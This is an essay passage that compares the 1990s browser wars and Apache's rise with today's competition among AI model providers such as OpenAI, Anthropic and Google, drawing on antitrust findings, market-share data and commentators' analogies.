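# The browser wars, the open-source web stack and competition among AI platforms

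## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

The browser wars were a contest in the second half of the 1990s between Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran most of the world's personal computers, and Netscape Communications, a young Californian company. Both made web browsers, the programs people use to view web pages, and web servers, the programs that send those pages out. Microsoft eventually won the browser contest, but both companies' servers lost to Apache, a free program written by a small group of independent developers. Investors, economists and publishers now use this episode to predict the future of the companies that sell access to large AI models, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They disagree about which of today's competitors resemble which of those in the 1990s, and some draw opposite conclusions from the same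 events.

### The two ends of the web

Tim Berners-Lee, a British scientist at the CERN physics laboratory, invented the web in 1989 and had the first browser and server running by the end of 1990, according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*. The two programs still divide the work in much the same way. When someone types an address or clicks a link, the browser uses the address to find the computer that holds the page and sends it a request. The web server, a program on that computer, finds the page or runs another program to generate it, then sends a reply. The reply includes a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page the server cannot find. The page arrives as text in HTML, a markup language that marks which parts are headings, links or pictures. The browser then requests each picture and draws the result on the screen.

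These messages follow the rules of HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. A protocol is a published set of rules that lets programs from different makers work together. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the official standard, defines HTTP as "a stateless application-level protocol", meaning that the server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones. Because the rules are public, any browser can communicate with any server, and neither maker needs the other's permission. CERN released its web software free of royalties in April 1993. By the end of 1994, the web had 10,000 servers, a fifth of them commercial, and 10 million users.

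Companies fought over that arrangement because one of them could take control of it. A company that made both the leading browser and the leading server could add features that worked only between its own two products, and the public rules would slowly stop mattering. It would then own a platform, a layer of technology on which other people build products and whose owner can set terms for them. Windows was the model. A program written for Windows calls on Windows functions through an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands, and must be rewritten to run on another system. Web pages ran in a browser on any system, so a browser could make Windows matter less. A server can be a platform too. The software behind Amazon or eBay runs on the company's own servers, and the customer needs only a browser.

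Apache was open source, meaning its licence let anyone read, change and redistribute its source code, the text that programmers write. The Linux operating system, the MySQL database and the programming language PHP were also open source. With Apache, they made up the LAMP stack (the P can also stand for Perl or Python), a set of free components that ran many websites.

The term "open source" fits AI models less neatly. Training a model produces billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output. Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, but they usually don't get its training data. They can train the model further, but they can't read the weights the way a programmer reads source code. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* accordingly lists open-weight AI and open source AI separately. A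 proprietary model, such as the main ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, stays on the computers of its owner or a licensed partner, and customers send it requests. With either kind of model, generating answers, which is called inference, uses computing power that somebody has to pay for.

### O'Reilly's version

Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technical publishing and training company, set out the most ambitious form of the comparison in an essay in the summer of 2026. It found readers quickly; Downes (2026), in *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, endorsed it on 14 August. The essay moves fast between history and advice, and it is easier to test as five separate claims:

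1. Netscape and Microsoft each tried to control both ends of the web, the browser and the server, in the belief that whoever held both would have a platform as strong as Microsoft's on the personal computer.
2. Neither of them got it.
3. Apache won the server side because it was modular. It stayed a plain web server with a clean extension interface, meaning a documented way to add functions without changing the core, and outsiders could build on it without asking anyone.
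4. OpenAI and Anthropic are now making the same strategic mistake as Netscape and Microsoft.
5. What keeps a market open is how easily people can swap one component for another. The licence on any single component matters less.

Documents and surveys from the 1990s can settle the first two, but the word "neither" is misleading. Microsoft did get the browser, though it didn't get both ends.

The third claim is harder to assess because it is about a cause, and O'Reilly once gave other causes. In *How the Web was almost won*, a 1999 article for Salon, he credited the Apache developers' commitment to open standards, and he suggested that Microsoft might have attacked the web's open technologies outright if the Justice Department had not been watching. He did not mention modular design. He also put Microsoft's server, Internet Information Server, in second place with a quarter of the market, which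 is hard to reconcile with the 2026 essay's description of it as "history" within a few years of Apache's start. None of this refutes the modularity claim, and a participant may well understand an event better after thirty years than after three. But O'Reilly wrote the older account when the details were fresh, and at least two rival explanations in it have not been ruled out.

In the 1990s, the mistake in claim 4 was packing every feature into one product. O'Reilly argues that AI companies do something similar when they train more and more of a model's behaviour into its weights, where nobody outside can see or edit it. Developers used to be able to adjust that behaviour through instructions and settings. He says less of it is adjustable with each new version, so developers end up renting a finished product instead of building with a component. This is so far a practitioner's impression,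 which he takes from a conversation with the technologist Drew Breunig and doesn't support with measurements. O'Reilly also praises Anthropic, one of the two companies he accuses of becoming more closed, for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data that is now hosted by a foundation under the Linux Foundation. His charge therefore makes most sense if it covers the model itself but not its connections to tools and data.

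O'Reilly supports the fifth claim with two cases. AT&T offered the Unix operating system under a proprietary licence, yet Unix thrived as a collaborative project because it consisted of small tools that passed text to one another in a standard way. OpenOffice, a rival to Microsoft's office programs, had an open licence but came as one large block of code and never gathered much of a community. These are only two cases, which O'Reilly chose himself, and they concern whether outsiders contribute to a project rather than whether a market stays open to competitors. In AI, he wants the model kept separate from the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a work loop) and from the context (the documents, history and data it receives for a task), so that a customer could replace any one of them and keep the rest.

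O'Reilly took part in this history and has been on the same side of it for thirty years. A programmer at his company created Viola, one of the early browsers. In the mid-1990s the company sold WebSite, a Windows web server that competed directly with Microsoft's, and promoted Linux and Perl. Justice Department officials questioned him about Microsoft's conduct (CNNfn, *Microsoft under scrutiny*, 1996). He now co-leads the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council. In *Protocols and Power*, written for the project, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argued that technology giants are hoarding users' data to lock them in and that open protocols are the remedy. The 2026 essay closes with an invitation to his company's free online conference on building with open source AI.

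### Who is Netscape?

In the more common version, OpenAI is Netscape and Google is Microsoft. Fred Wilson, a venture capitalist at Union Square Ventures, made this comparison in a November 2025 post, "Netscape and Microsoft Redux?", which Battelle (2025) quotes and discusses in *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?*. An upstart creates a market and leads it, until a slow incumbent responds and uses what it already owns to take the lead. The investor Michael Burry did much to popularise the idea, according to *Bolting AI vs Reimagining*. Wilson himself was interested in what such a fight can distract people from, since the search engine turned out to be the most valuable product of the early web. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) had made a similar point that February, noting that Google did not yet exist when Netscape and Microsoft were fighting.

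Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, make the same comparison in detail, with ChatGPT in Netscape's position and Google in Microsoft's. All three work for Bates White, an economic consultancy in Washington, but they write for competition lawyers and regulators on their own behalf, not the firm's. They find a close resemblance. Three-quarters of internet users had adopted Netscape's browser within four months of its launch, and ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Microsoft and Google both reacted with alarm, responded at first with a weaker product, and then promoted it through channels they already controlled, which were Windows for Microsoft and Search, Android and Chrome for Google.

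They also list three differences. First, serving one more browser user costs almost nothing, while every use of an AI product costs money, which favours companies with their own chips or with profits from another business. Second, people used one browser but often use several AI products at once, which economists call multi-homing, and this makes a single winner less likely. Third, AI advances in months, while browsers advanced in yearly releases, and much of the know-how belongs to researchers who can leave and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

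Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raises a different objection to comparing Google with Microsoft. *Bolting AI vs Reimagining* quotes him predicting that Google will be slow to give up its search business, perhaps the best in the industry, and that adding AI to search will work less well than designing a product around AI from the start. Altman has an interest in saying so because OpenAI competes with Google, but Google's position does differ from Microsoft's. Microsoft could give a browser away and go on selling Windows as before, whereas a chatbot that answers questions directly may draw users away from the search page on which Google sells advertisements.

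The comparison with Netscape also fits less well than it once did, because Netscape was a single upstart with no equivalent, and by late 2026 AI had two. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, with each company worth around $1.2 trillion.

Others also compare OpenAI to Netscape but name different companies as today's Microsoft. Ben-Zur, in *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape*, thinks the important question is who owns the default product, the one already in front of people when they sit down to work. One answer is Microsoft itself, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and also sells AI to many of the same customers. Ben-Zur also points to Nvidia, whose chips nearly every AI company has to buy. Ben-Zur runs an advisory firm, and the piece reads like strategic advice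 to find the layer where others must pay and to avoid getting attached to the wrong one.

Marsland (2026), in *We're replaying the browser wars of the 1990s*, reverses the comparison and casts OpenAI and Anthropic as Microsoft. When a user asks ChatGPT or Claude for a newsletter or a graphic, the assistant calls on Mailchimp or Canva in the background. The AI company can see which tools people use and where they get stuck, and could build the same functions itself. Marsland writes on the site of Pootlepress, which offers free add-ons for the website software WordPress, so he has ties to the trade he thinks is in danger.

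OpenAI has now been cast as Netscape, as one half of a Netscape-and-Microsoft pair, and as Microsoft. The comparisons vary partly because the 1990s saw two contests with opposite results. Microsoft beat Netscape in browsers by supplying its own with Windows, but free software beat both companies in servers. Wilson and Chan and colleagues see Google as the danger to OpenAI because they reason from the browser contest. O'Reilly reasons from the server contest, so he sees the danger to OpenAI and Anthropic as coming from everyone else. He had complained in 1999 that the judge in the Microsoft antitrust case looked only at browsers, when the server was becoming the real platform.

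### Or is it AOL?

John Battelle, a journalist and a founding editor of *Wired*, suspects that Wilson is right about the pattern but has picked the wrong decade for the comparison. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may be more like CompuServe, AOL and MSN, the online services that people used before the web. Subscribers dialled in to the company's computers and found what it had chosen to offer.

Battelle reaches this conclusion by asking what problem search solved. The early web had grown too large for people to find things, and Google used the links between pages to judge which ones were worth finding. In December 2025, he argued that the matching problem for chatbots was that they could talk but could not do anything. The industry responded with agents, AI programs that act on a user's behalf, but he thought they did not work because the internet was hostile to them. Amazon's terms of service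 prohibit them, and most commercial sites block non-human visitors because the sites depend on advertising aimed at people and profit from knowing more than their customers do. He thought an internet fit for agents would need a redesign as radical as the web itself, and that until then chatbots would remain closed systems, as AOL was.

Part of this went out of date within a year, because the assistants that Marsland describes do act, through connections to outside services. The point about permission still holds. A browser could open any public page without a prior agreement, while an agent can do only what the outside service allows. Battelle's timeline also simplifies a little. MSN opened in 1995, when the web already had millions of users, and AOL did well enough in the web's first years to buy Netscape at the end of 1998.

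Writers can draw different conclusions from a comparison with AOL. Battelle sees AOL as the closed service that the web made obsolete. Parekh, in an earlier issue of his newsletter, compared OpenAI with AOL as a compliment, because both led their markets by getting a new technology to ordinary people quickly and cheaply.

### How to judge a comparison like this

Historical analogies deserve some suspicion. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* cites research in which an appeal to history moved public support for a foreign policy action by about 7 percent, and adds that people who use such analogies tend to have made up their minds already. Nearly everyone in the preceding pages sells, invests in or campaigns for something related to the comparison, which is a reason to check their arguments but does not make those arguments wrong.

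The standard tool for checking an analogy comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt, who studied the American presidency, and the historian Ernest May. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* gives May's procedure in its simplest form. The user writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and labels one column "similar" and the other "different". The manifesto advises anyone who cannot list at least three entries in each column to consult a historian. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) describes a third step, asking what the similarities and differences imply, and recommends repeating the exercise with several past cases.

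Two full columns prove little by themselves. An analogical argument infers a further similarity from known ones, and *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains that such an argument can give its conclusion only some degree of support. How much depends on whether the shared features caused the outcome. Netscape and OpenAI are both Californian, for example, but that is no reason to expect OpenAI to end up like Netscape. For each entry on the sheet, one therefore has to ask whether the 1990s would have ended differently without it.

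O'Reilly's version of the comparison depends on which explanation of the 1990s is right. If Apache won mainly because it was free, the comparison carries over badly, because a web server is cheap to run once someone has copied it, while a model that is free to download still needs expensive chips for every answer. If Apache won because outsiders could extend it, the cost of chips matters less, and the question is whether outsiders can extend and replace the parts of an AI product. If Microsoft held back because the Justice Department was watching, the relevant evidence today is what competition authorities are doing, however the software is designed. The version that casts Google as Microsoft also depends on why events turned out as they did. Bundling worked in the 1990s because most people stuck with the browser that came with their computer, so its effect today depends on how many people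 will settle for the chatbot that comes with their phone.

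## What were Netscape and Microsoft fighting over, and how did each try to win?

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. Netscape planned to make its money from servers, and Microsoft already made its money from Windows. Each company cared about the browser because of how it could affect that business.

Most of the evidence about Microsoft's side comes from the antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard the case without a jury and issued his *Findings of Fact* in November 1999. Microsoft disputed his conclusions, but the findings quote the company's internal email at length.

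### An almost free browser

Jim Clark, the founder of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, started Netscape in April 1994 with Marc Andreessen, who had created the popular Mosaic browser at the University of Illinois. The university gave Mosaic away, and the two founders decided to give their browser away too and sell server software to companies. *The rise of Netscape*, a July 1995 article in *Fortune* (Sprout, 1995), listed the company's prices. Navigator with customer support cost $39. An entry-level server cost $1,495, one that could take credit card payments securely cost $5,000, and specialised servers that handled databases of online customers cost $50,000.

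According to Hoffmann's *Browser Wars*, Andreessen called the pricing of Netscape's browser "free, but not free". Anyone could download a test version for free, and universities and non-profits got free licences, but companies had to pay. Andreessen said the lesson from Microsoft was that a firm whose product is everywhere has many ways to profit from it later.

*Netscape fixes Apache in its sights* (Wingfield, 1996) reports figures from Netscape's annual report showing that Navigator and other client products brought in 58 percent of revenue in the last quarter of 1995, while servers and applications brought in 29 percent. Sprout had written that Netscape made its money from hefty server fees. Because most of the revenue came from the supposed giveaway rather than the products it was meant to sell, a free competitor could hurt Netscape far more than its plan implied.

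Many of those customers were companies building intranets, private webs for their own staff. Sun Microsystems, for example, had more than 500 web servers for its employees, many running Netscape's software. As Microsoft gained ground, Netscape bet on this market with Communicator, a 1997 package that The History of the Web describes as combining the browser with email, discussion forums, a calendar, an address book and a page editor. Communicator fits O'Reilly's criticism that 1990s companies packed every feature into one product, but it sold well to corporations and kept Netscape in business. In January 1998 Netscape stopped charging for the browser. Client software had brought in most of its revenue two years earlier, but the company now depended on servers, corporate software and its portal site, Netcenter.

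### Why a browser threatened Windows

People who buy a personal computer want the operating system that runs the most applications, and programmers want to write for the system with the most buyers. By the late 1990s Windows ran more than 70,000 applications and held over 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, but gave up in 1996 after reaching about 2,500 applications and a tenth of the market. Apple had more than 12,000 applications and still drew few people away from Windows. The District Court called this obstacle to rival systems the applications barrier to entry.

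Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened the main advantage of Windows, which was that it had the most applications. People could use Navigator without giving up Windows, so it could spread among Windows users. Navigator also had its own API, and Netscape had adapted the browser to more than fifteen operating systems. A program that relied only on Navigator's functions would therefore run on all of them without rewriting. If programmers wrote enough software this way, buyers would no longer need Windows to get the widest choice of applications. In May 1995 Netscape gained an ally in Sun, whose new Java language also let programs run on different operating systems. Netscape agreed to include the software for running Java programs with every copy of Navigator.

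That same month, Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, warned in a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave" that Netscape's strategy was to "move the key API into the client to commoditize the underlying operating system". If the strategy worked, Windows would become one of several interchangeable operating systems.

The threat Microsoft's executives were trying to stop was a long way off and might never have materialized. Windows 98 offered programmers nearly ten thousand functions, while Navigator and Java together offered fewer than a thousand, too few to write a full word processor. Jackson thought the barrier would take several years to erode even if developers took up the new approach, and he was not sure they would.

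Microsoft first tried to persuade Netscape to divide the browser market. At a meeting on 21 June 1995, it proposed to make the browser for Windows 95 and leave Netscape free to make browsers for the Macintosh, Unix and older versions of Windows. It also offered to help Netscape write server applications, provided they relied on Microsoft's internet technology. This seems to conflict with O'Reilly's first claim, that both companies set out to control both browsers and servers. In mid-1995 Microsoft was ready to leave a good deal of server software to Netscape, and the official Sprout quoted about selling a web server said only that it was a smart idea.

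The two sides never agreed on what kind of meeting it had been. Andreessen joked afterwards that he had expected to find a bloody computer monitor in his bed, while Hoffmann reports that Microsoft called the meeting a setup by Netscape. It is clearer that the meeting delayed Netscape's browser for Windows 95, which appeared well after the system itself and missed most of the Christmas season. Netscape had needed technical details of how Windows 95 connected to networks, and a Microsoft representative had said it could have them at once or in three months, depending on how the meeting ended. Netscape received them in late October.

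### Free, bundled and hard to avoid

Microsoft also needed a browser that people would be content to use. It built the first Internet Explorer on licensed Mosaic code, and it was plainly worse than Navigator. From 1995 Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on improvements, and the team grew from five or six developers to over a thousand by 1999. Version 3.0, released in 1996, came close to Navigator in quality, and version 4.0, released in late 1997, won about as many reviews as it lost.

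Microsoft first planned to charge for Internet Explorer as part of an add-on pack for Windows 95, but senior executives dropped that plan in 1995. A company often gains by making a complement (a product people use with its own) cheap, and a free browser could make Windows more attractive. Jackson accepted that Microsoft might have charged nothing in any case, since IBM had already announced free browsing software for OS/2. But Navigator made a Windows PC just as ready for the internet as Internet Explorer did, so the aim of selling more copies of Windows could not explain why Microsoft paid other firms to keep Navigator away from customers. The District Court concluded that Microsoft did so to protect the applications barrier.

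From July 1995 PC makers received Windows 95 with Internet Explorer included, under a licence that forbade them to delete it. A year later Microsoft's engineers began putting browser code in the same files as code that Windows needed, so deleting those files would cripple the system. Bundling had still gained Microsoft little market share by January 1997, when James Allchin, a senior executive, complained to a colleague that Netscape had 80 percent of the market and Microsoft less than 20. He wanted to bind the browser to Windows more tightly, and Microsoft delayed Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4.0 was ready to include.

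Several PC makers still promoted Navigator themselves. Compaq, the biggest buyer of Windows, replaced the Internet Explorer icon on its Presario computers with an icon for both Navigator and an internet provider that supplied it. On 31 May 1996 Microsoft notified Compaq that it would end Compaq's Windows licence, and Compaq restored the Internet Explorer icon in June. Microsoft also barred all PC makers from changing the sequence of screens that a new owner saw first or loading another interface over the Windows desktop. A research manager at Hewlett-Packard wrote back that customers were making more support calls and returning more machines, and that his company would choose another supplier if it had one.

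Still, no Windows licence forbade PC makers to install Navigator, and the desktop had room for more than forty extra icons. The cost of supporting confused customers deterred most of them. Three support calls from one customer could wipe out the profit on a PC, and having two browsers on the same screen made calls more likely. Since PC makers could not remove Internet Explorer, many left Navigator out. Microsoft eventually guaranteed Compaq the lowest Windows prices in the industry.

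The other main way to reach users was through the companies that sold internet access. AOL, the largest, had about five million subscribers. On 11 March 1996 it chose Navigator for GNN, a side service with 2 or 3 percent as many subscribers, and the next day it announced Internet Explorer for its main service. AOL promised that other browsers would make up no more than 15 percent of the copies it shipped. In return it got the software and engineering help for free, along with a place in a folder on the Windows desktop. Gates had resisted giving AOL the desktop placement because it would hurt MSN, Microsoft's own online service. Under a second agreement that October, Microsoft paid AOL at most $2.1 million to move its existing subscribers to Internet Explorer. In a year the share of them using AOL software that included Internet Explorer rose from 34 percent to 92 percent.

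AOL also had a technical reason to choose Internet Explorer. Microsoft had built version 3.0 in components, so AOL could put the browsing part inside its own program under its own name. Netscape had promised a version of Navigator that could do the same but hadn't finished it. O'Reilly credits modular design for Apache's success, and in this deal Microsoft had the more modular product. According to the District Court, AOL would still have liked to offer Navigator too, but gave that up mainly for Microsoft's help and the desktop placement.

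Microsoft pressed Apple in much the same way. About 90 percent of Macintosh owners who used an office suite used Microsoft's, and in 1997 Microsoft threatened to cancel the Macintosh version. That August, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the Macintosh's default browser.

### Tying the browser to the server

By 1995 Netscape was selling a feature that needed both its browser and its server. When a shopper used Navigator to visit an online mall running Netscape's server, Netscape's encryption protected the shopper's card number in transit. A shopper using Mosaic had to send the number by ordinary email. Any browser could display the mall's pages, but Sprout noted that Navigator users got the special service. This shows that O'Reilly's first claim is right, at least for Netscape.

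Both companies also used HTML to favour their own products, adding features that only their own browser could display properly, as O'Reilly recalled in his Salon article. When a popular site used such a feature, visitors with the other browser saw a worse page and had a reason to switch. Each visitor who switched made it safer for other sites to use the feature. In 1997 Microsoft gave 24 content companies, including Disney and Intuit, prominent links in a new feature of the Windows desktop. In return, they agreed not to promote any major rival browser and to build their sites with Microsoft technology such as ActiveX, its system for putting small programs in web pages. Some also had to create material that worked only in Internet Explorer or looked best there.

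Microsoft used one contract to promote its technology in both the browser and the web server. EarthLink, an internet provider, paid Microsoft a fee for each customer who signed up through Windows. Microsoft offered to cut that fee by ten dollars if EarthLink put at least two ActiveX programs on its home page and ran FrontPage extensions, Microsoft's add-ons for web servers, on the machines that hosted its customers' sites.

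None of this seems to have worked very well. The District Court found too little evidence that the requirements to use Microsoft's page technology had cut Navigator's share. Most developers still insisted that their pages look about as good in Navigator, because so many visitors used it. Jackson also declined to find that Microsoft wanted a web mostly closed to other browsers, though he said that "the suspicion lingers". O'Reilly went further in 1999, writing that without Apache, the web's protocols would have belonged almost entirely to Microsoft.

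Microsoft repeated its browser tactics with web servers. It included a free one, Internet Information Server, with NT Server, the more expensive of two versions of its business operating system. Here Microsoft did have the usual reason for giving away a complement, since Wingfield reported that it hoped free server software would sell Windows. Netscape and O'Reilly's company responded by telling customers to buy the cheaper version, NT Workstation, and run a rival web server on it. In June 1996 Microsoft changed the Workstation licence to forbid that use, saying the product was unsuitable for it. Andrew Schulman, a former editor at O'Reilly's company, and Mark Russinovich then showed that changing a few settings turned one version into the other. O'Reilly, who tells this story in Salon, was selling one of the products that the new licence shut out. The tactic won Microsoft the largest share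 of web servers on its own system, but most web servers ran on Unix, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

### Who used which browser

Nobody counted every browser, and the figures depend on who was counting. The table gives the main ones from the 1990s.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | about 67% | just being released | Dataquest's estimate of browsers in use on the web, in Sprout |
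| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | Microsoft's own estimates, in the District Court findings |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | Advertisements displayed, counted by AdKnowledge, same findings |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft's own estimates, same findings |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | Advertisements displayed, counted by AdKnowledge, same findings |

The first figure is a little below the three-quarters that Chan and colleagues give for Netscape's first four months. The last figure probably understates Internet Explorer's share by about five points, because AOL stored copies of pages on its own machines and AdKnowledge missed some visits to those copies. Microsoft's economic witness offered a survey in which Navigator's share held steady at 55 or 56 percent through most of 1997. Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's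 own planners had used other numbers.

AOL accepted an estimate that Navigator's American users grew from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998, even as its share fell, because the web was growing faster.

Forecasters then underestimated how many users would switch from Navigator to Internet Explorer. Microsoft's best model put Internet Explorer's share at 60 to 68 percent in early 2001, and AOL expected Navigator to keep at least 35 percent until late 2000. By 2002, according to the economics textbook by Cowen and Tabarrok, Internet Explorer had taken almost all of Netscape's share. O'Reilly's second claim, that neither company won both the browser and the server, is true only because Microsoft did not win the server.

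### Distribution or quality?

On the day Jackson issued his findings, Microsoft (1999) replied that consumers choose the best products. The District Court had tested that idea by comparing internet providers with different contracts. Between January 1997 and August 1998, Internet Explorer's share rose from about 20 to about 30 percent among customers of providers that had accepted no restrictions on other browsers. At AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe, which had accepted the tightest restrictions, it rose from 22 to 87 percent. Both groups were offered the same browser, so quality can't explain a gap that wide. Some of the gap may reflect AOL's customers, who were less experienced and less likely to look for an alternative.

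The timing supports the same conclusion. Internet Explorer's share began to climb quickly after the release of version 3.0, which Jackson judged roughly equal to Navigator, and months before version 4.0 began to win many reviews. Walt Mossberg, an influential reviewer, preferred version 3.0 to Navigator in the summer of 1996, but a Microsoft presentation from February 1998 described the two companies' browsers as "parity products".

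*Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) statistically compares the effects of technical improvement and distribution with new PCs on browser choice. Distribution had more effect both on whether people used the newest version of a browser and on which brand they chose. *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), a blog post that draws on an interview with Yin, includes Bresnahan and Yin's estimate that distribution was twice as important as technical progress. That ratio describes how fast browsers spread through the population, so it doesn't mean that distribution caused two-thirds of Netscape's losses.

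People may have kept the browser they were given because downloading another over a telephone line was slow, because the two products seemed much alike, or because finding out what else existed took effort. Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, found the third reason far more important than the other two. They had survey answers from people about the browsers they used and could check whether the answers were correct, so they treated mistakes as a sign that someone was poorly informed. They expected poorly informed people to stay with the default more often, and the data showed that they did. The paper is an unfinished draft. It studies people who kept an old version of their browser, so applying its result to the choice between Netscape and Microsoft is an inference.

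Internet Explorer grew quickly once it was about as good as Navigator and Microsoft's contracts had closed the other easy routes to new users. Eighteen months of bundling had left it with a share below 20 percent, so the evidence suggests that bundling alone did not beat Netscape. Any comparison of Google to Microsoft therefore has to consider exclusive contracts as well as the products Google already owns.

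### What the courts upheld

In April 2000 Jackson issued his conclusions of law, which PBS published. He found that Microsoft's dominant share and the applications barrier together created a presumption of monopoly power. He held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, tried to monopolise browsers, and illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows.

Only the first of those holdings survived. In *United States v. Microsoft*, decided on 28 June 2001, seven judges of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously that Microsoft had a monopoly in PC operating systems and had broken the law to keep it. They upheld Jackson's rulings against most of Microsoft's limits on PC makers, against its mixing of browser code with Windows code, and against its exclusive deals with AOL, other access providers and Apple. They found nothing illegal in the browser's price, holding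 that even a monopolist may give a product away or pay people to take it.

The judges reversed the ruling on browsers because the plaintiffs had neither properly defined a browser market nor shown that barriers protected it. They also cleared the deals with content companies, which Jackson had found no proof had affected Navigator. They set aside his ruling on tying and asked for a new inquiry to weigh the benefits of bundling against its harms, but the government later dropped the claim. They also threw out his order to break up Microsoft.

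Some economists thought that even the part of the case that survived appeal overlooked what users had gained. *The Microsoft Case*, an economic analysis of the same conduct, argues that consumers benefited significantly from the free browser, its integration into Windows and the payments to online services. At least on price, this is compatible with the appeals court's ruling, since the benefit of a free browser was a separate matter from the contracts that kept Navigator away from users.

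### Netscape gives away its code

By 1997 some of Netscape's engineers wanted a different way to compete with Microsoft. Frank Hecker, a technical manager, wrote a 30-page paper proposing that the company publish the browser's source code. He argued that Netscape could compete only if more people and companies worked on its software and had a stake in its success. The chief executive, James Barksdale, surprised most people by agreeing. On 23 January 1998, Netscape announced that its browser would be free and that the company would release millions of lines of code to the public through a project called Mozilla.

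The release did not save Navigator. The History of the Web describes years of infighting and rewriting, during which the programmers abandoned version 5, and Mozilla's successful browser, Firefox, came too late to help Netscape. This lends some support to O'Reilly's fifth claim, since an open licence on a very large program did not quickly produce a competitive product.

AOL agreed to buy Netscape on 24 November 1998 for $4.3 billion in stock. Under a related agreement, Sun took over the development and sale of Netscape's server software, separating it from the browser. AOL wanted the portal site, the brand and the staff, and had little interest in reviving Navigator. Its executives told the board that switching AOL's subscribers to Netscape's browser would turn an even split of the market into a 65 to 35 lead over Microsoft. They recommended against it because Microsoft would then remove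 AOL from the Windows desktop. AOL continued to supply Internet Explorer to its subscribers, who numbered sixteen million by the time of Jackson's findings.

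## How did Apache win the web server, and how complete was the win?

Apache began as a set of repairs to NCSA httpd, a free web server from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, where Andreessen had created Mosaic. In October 1994 a straw poll at a web conference in Chicago found that 90 percent of the webmasters present ran NCSA httpd. MacManus, in *1995*, a history of that year's web servers, takes the figure from a handbook of the period. The server's author, Rob McCool, had left the centre by the time of the poll. He went to Netscape, where he wrote the company's server.

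### Webmasters pool their repairs

After McCool left, development at NCSA stalled, and webmasters fixed the program themselves. They shared the fixes as patches, small files that list the lines to change. Brian Behlendorf, who ran the *Wired* magazine site HotWired, wrote one because the NCSA server could not check passwords for all of HotWired's members. NCSA was not merging such patches into its own version. Apache Week (1996), a newsletter about the project, adds that nobody was sure what licence the next NCSA version would have.

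In February 1995 eight webmasters set up a mailing list and a shared machine, using bandwidth that HotWired donated. According to the Apache HTTP Server Project's *About Apache*, they took version 1.3 of the NCSA server, added every published fix and worthwhile improvement they could find, and tested the result on their own sites. Apache's change log for 18 March credits patches from seven people and from CERT, a computer security response team. The first official public release followed in April. Behlendorf later called the effort "more an act of self-preservation" than an attempt to build a great server. He also chose the name, and said he had not noticed that it sounded like "a patchy" server.

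The group was on good terms with its competitors. *About Apache* records that two NCSA developers joined the list in March as honorary members. McCool was also on the list. *The User-Developer Convergence*, a thesis that reconstructs the project from its email archive, says he answered the group's technical questions that month while working on Netscape's competing product. He explained how Netscape's server handled many visitors at once and where that method broke down. He also said his old NCSA code leaked memory "like a sieve".

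Pooling patches soon stopped working. *The User-Developer Convergence* reports that by late April developers were complaining about having to fit each new feature into a program that wasn't designed for it. Releases needed votes, and people stopped voting. Traffic on the mailing list halved between April and May, and by June it was a quarter of the April level. Rob Hartill kept the releases going almost alone and started 44 percent of the discussions. The Apache project was four months old and close to stalling, much as NCSA's had.

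In mid-June Robert Thau, a programmer at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, told the list about Shambhala, a "garage project" in which he had rewritten the server as a small core with separate modules around it. He described the aim as a "tinkertoy" server that people could extend with code they found valuable without complicating the program for everyone else. Developers began switching to Shambhala within weeks, and several moved their own features into the new structure. The group adopted Thau's code in July and released Apache 1.0 on 1 December 1995.

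### One request, eight phases

The usual way to extend a web server was the Common Gateway Interface (CGI). The server starts a separate program for each request, and that program reads its settings, produces a page and exits. Thau (1996) argues in *Design considerations for the Apache Server API* that starting a program for every request is slow, and that a CGI program can't easily change how the server itself works, such as how it checks passwords or what it logs. An extension interface solves both problems by letting outside code run inside the server, where it can load its settings once.

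The difficulty is that someone who writes a new password check doesn't want to rewrite everything else as well. The server has to hand the request to the new code at the right moment and then take it back. Thau therefore split the handling of a request into eight phases, which the programming notes in Debian's copy of Apache 1.3 list in full. Suppose a subscriber's browser asks a magazine's site for the page /members/report.html:

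1. **Address to file.** The server works out which file the address refers to. The module mod_alias can map /members to a folder somewhere else on the disk.
2. **Identity.** The module mod_auth compares the subscriber's name and password with a stored list.
3. **Permission.** The server checks whether this particular subscriber may see this page.
4. **Other access rules.** The module mod_access can refuse requests from certain network addresses.
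5. **File type.** From the ending ".html", mod_mime concludes that the file is a web page.
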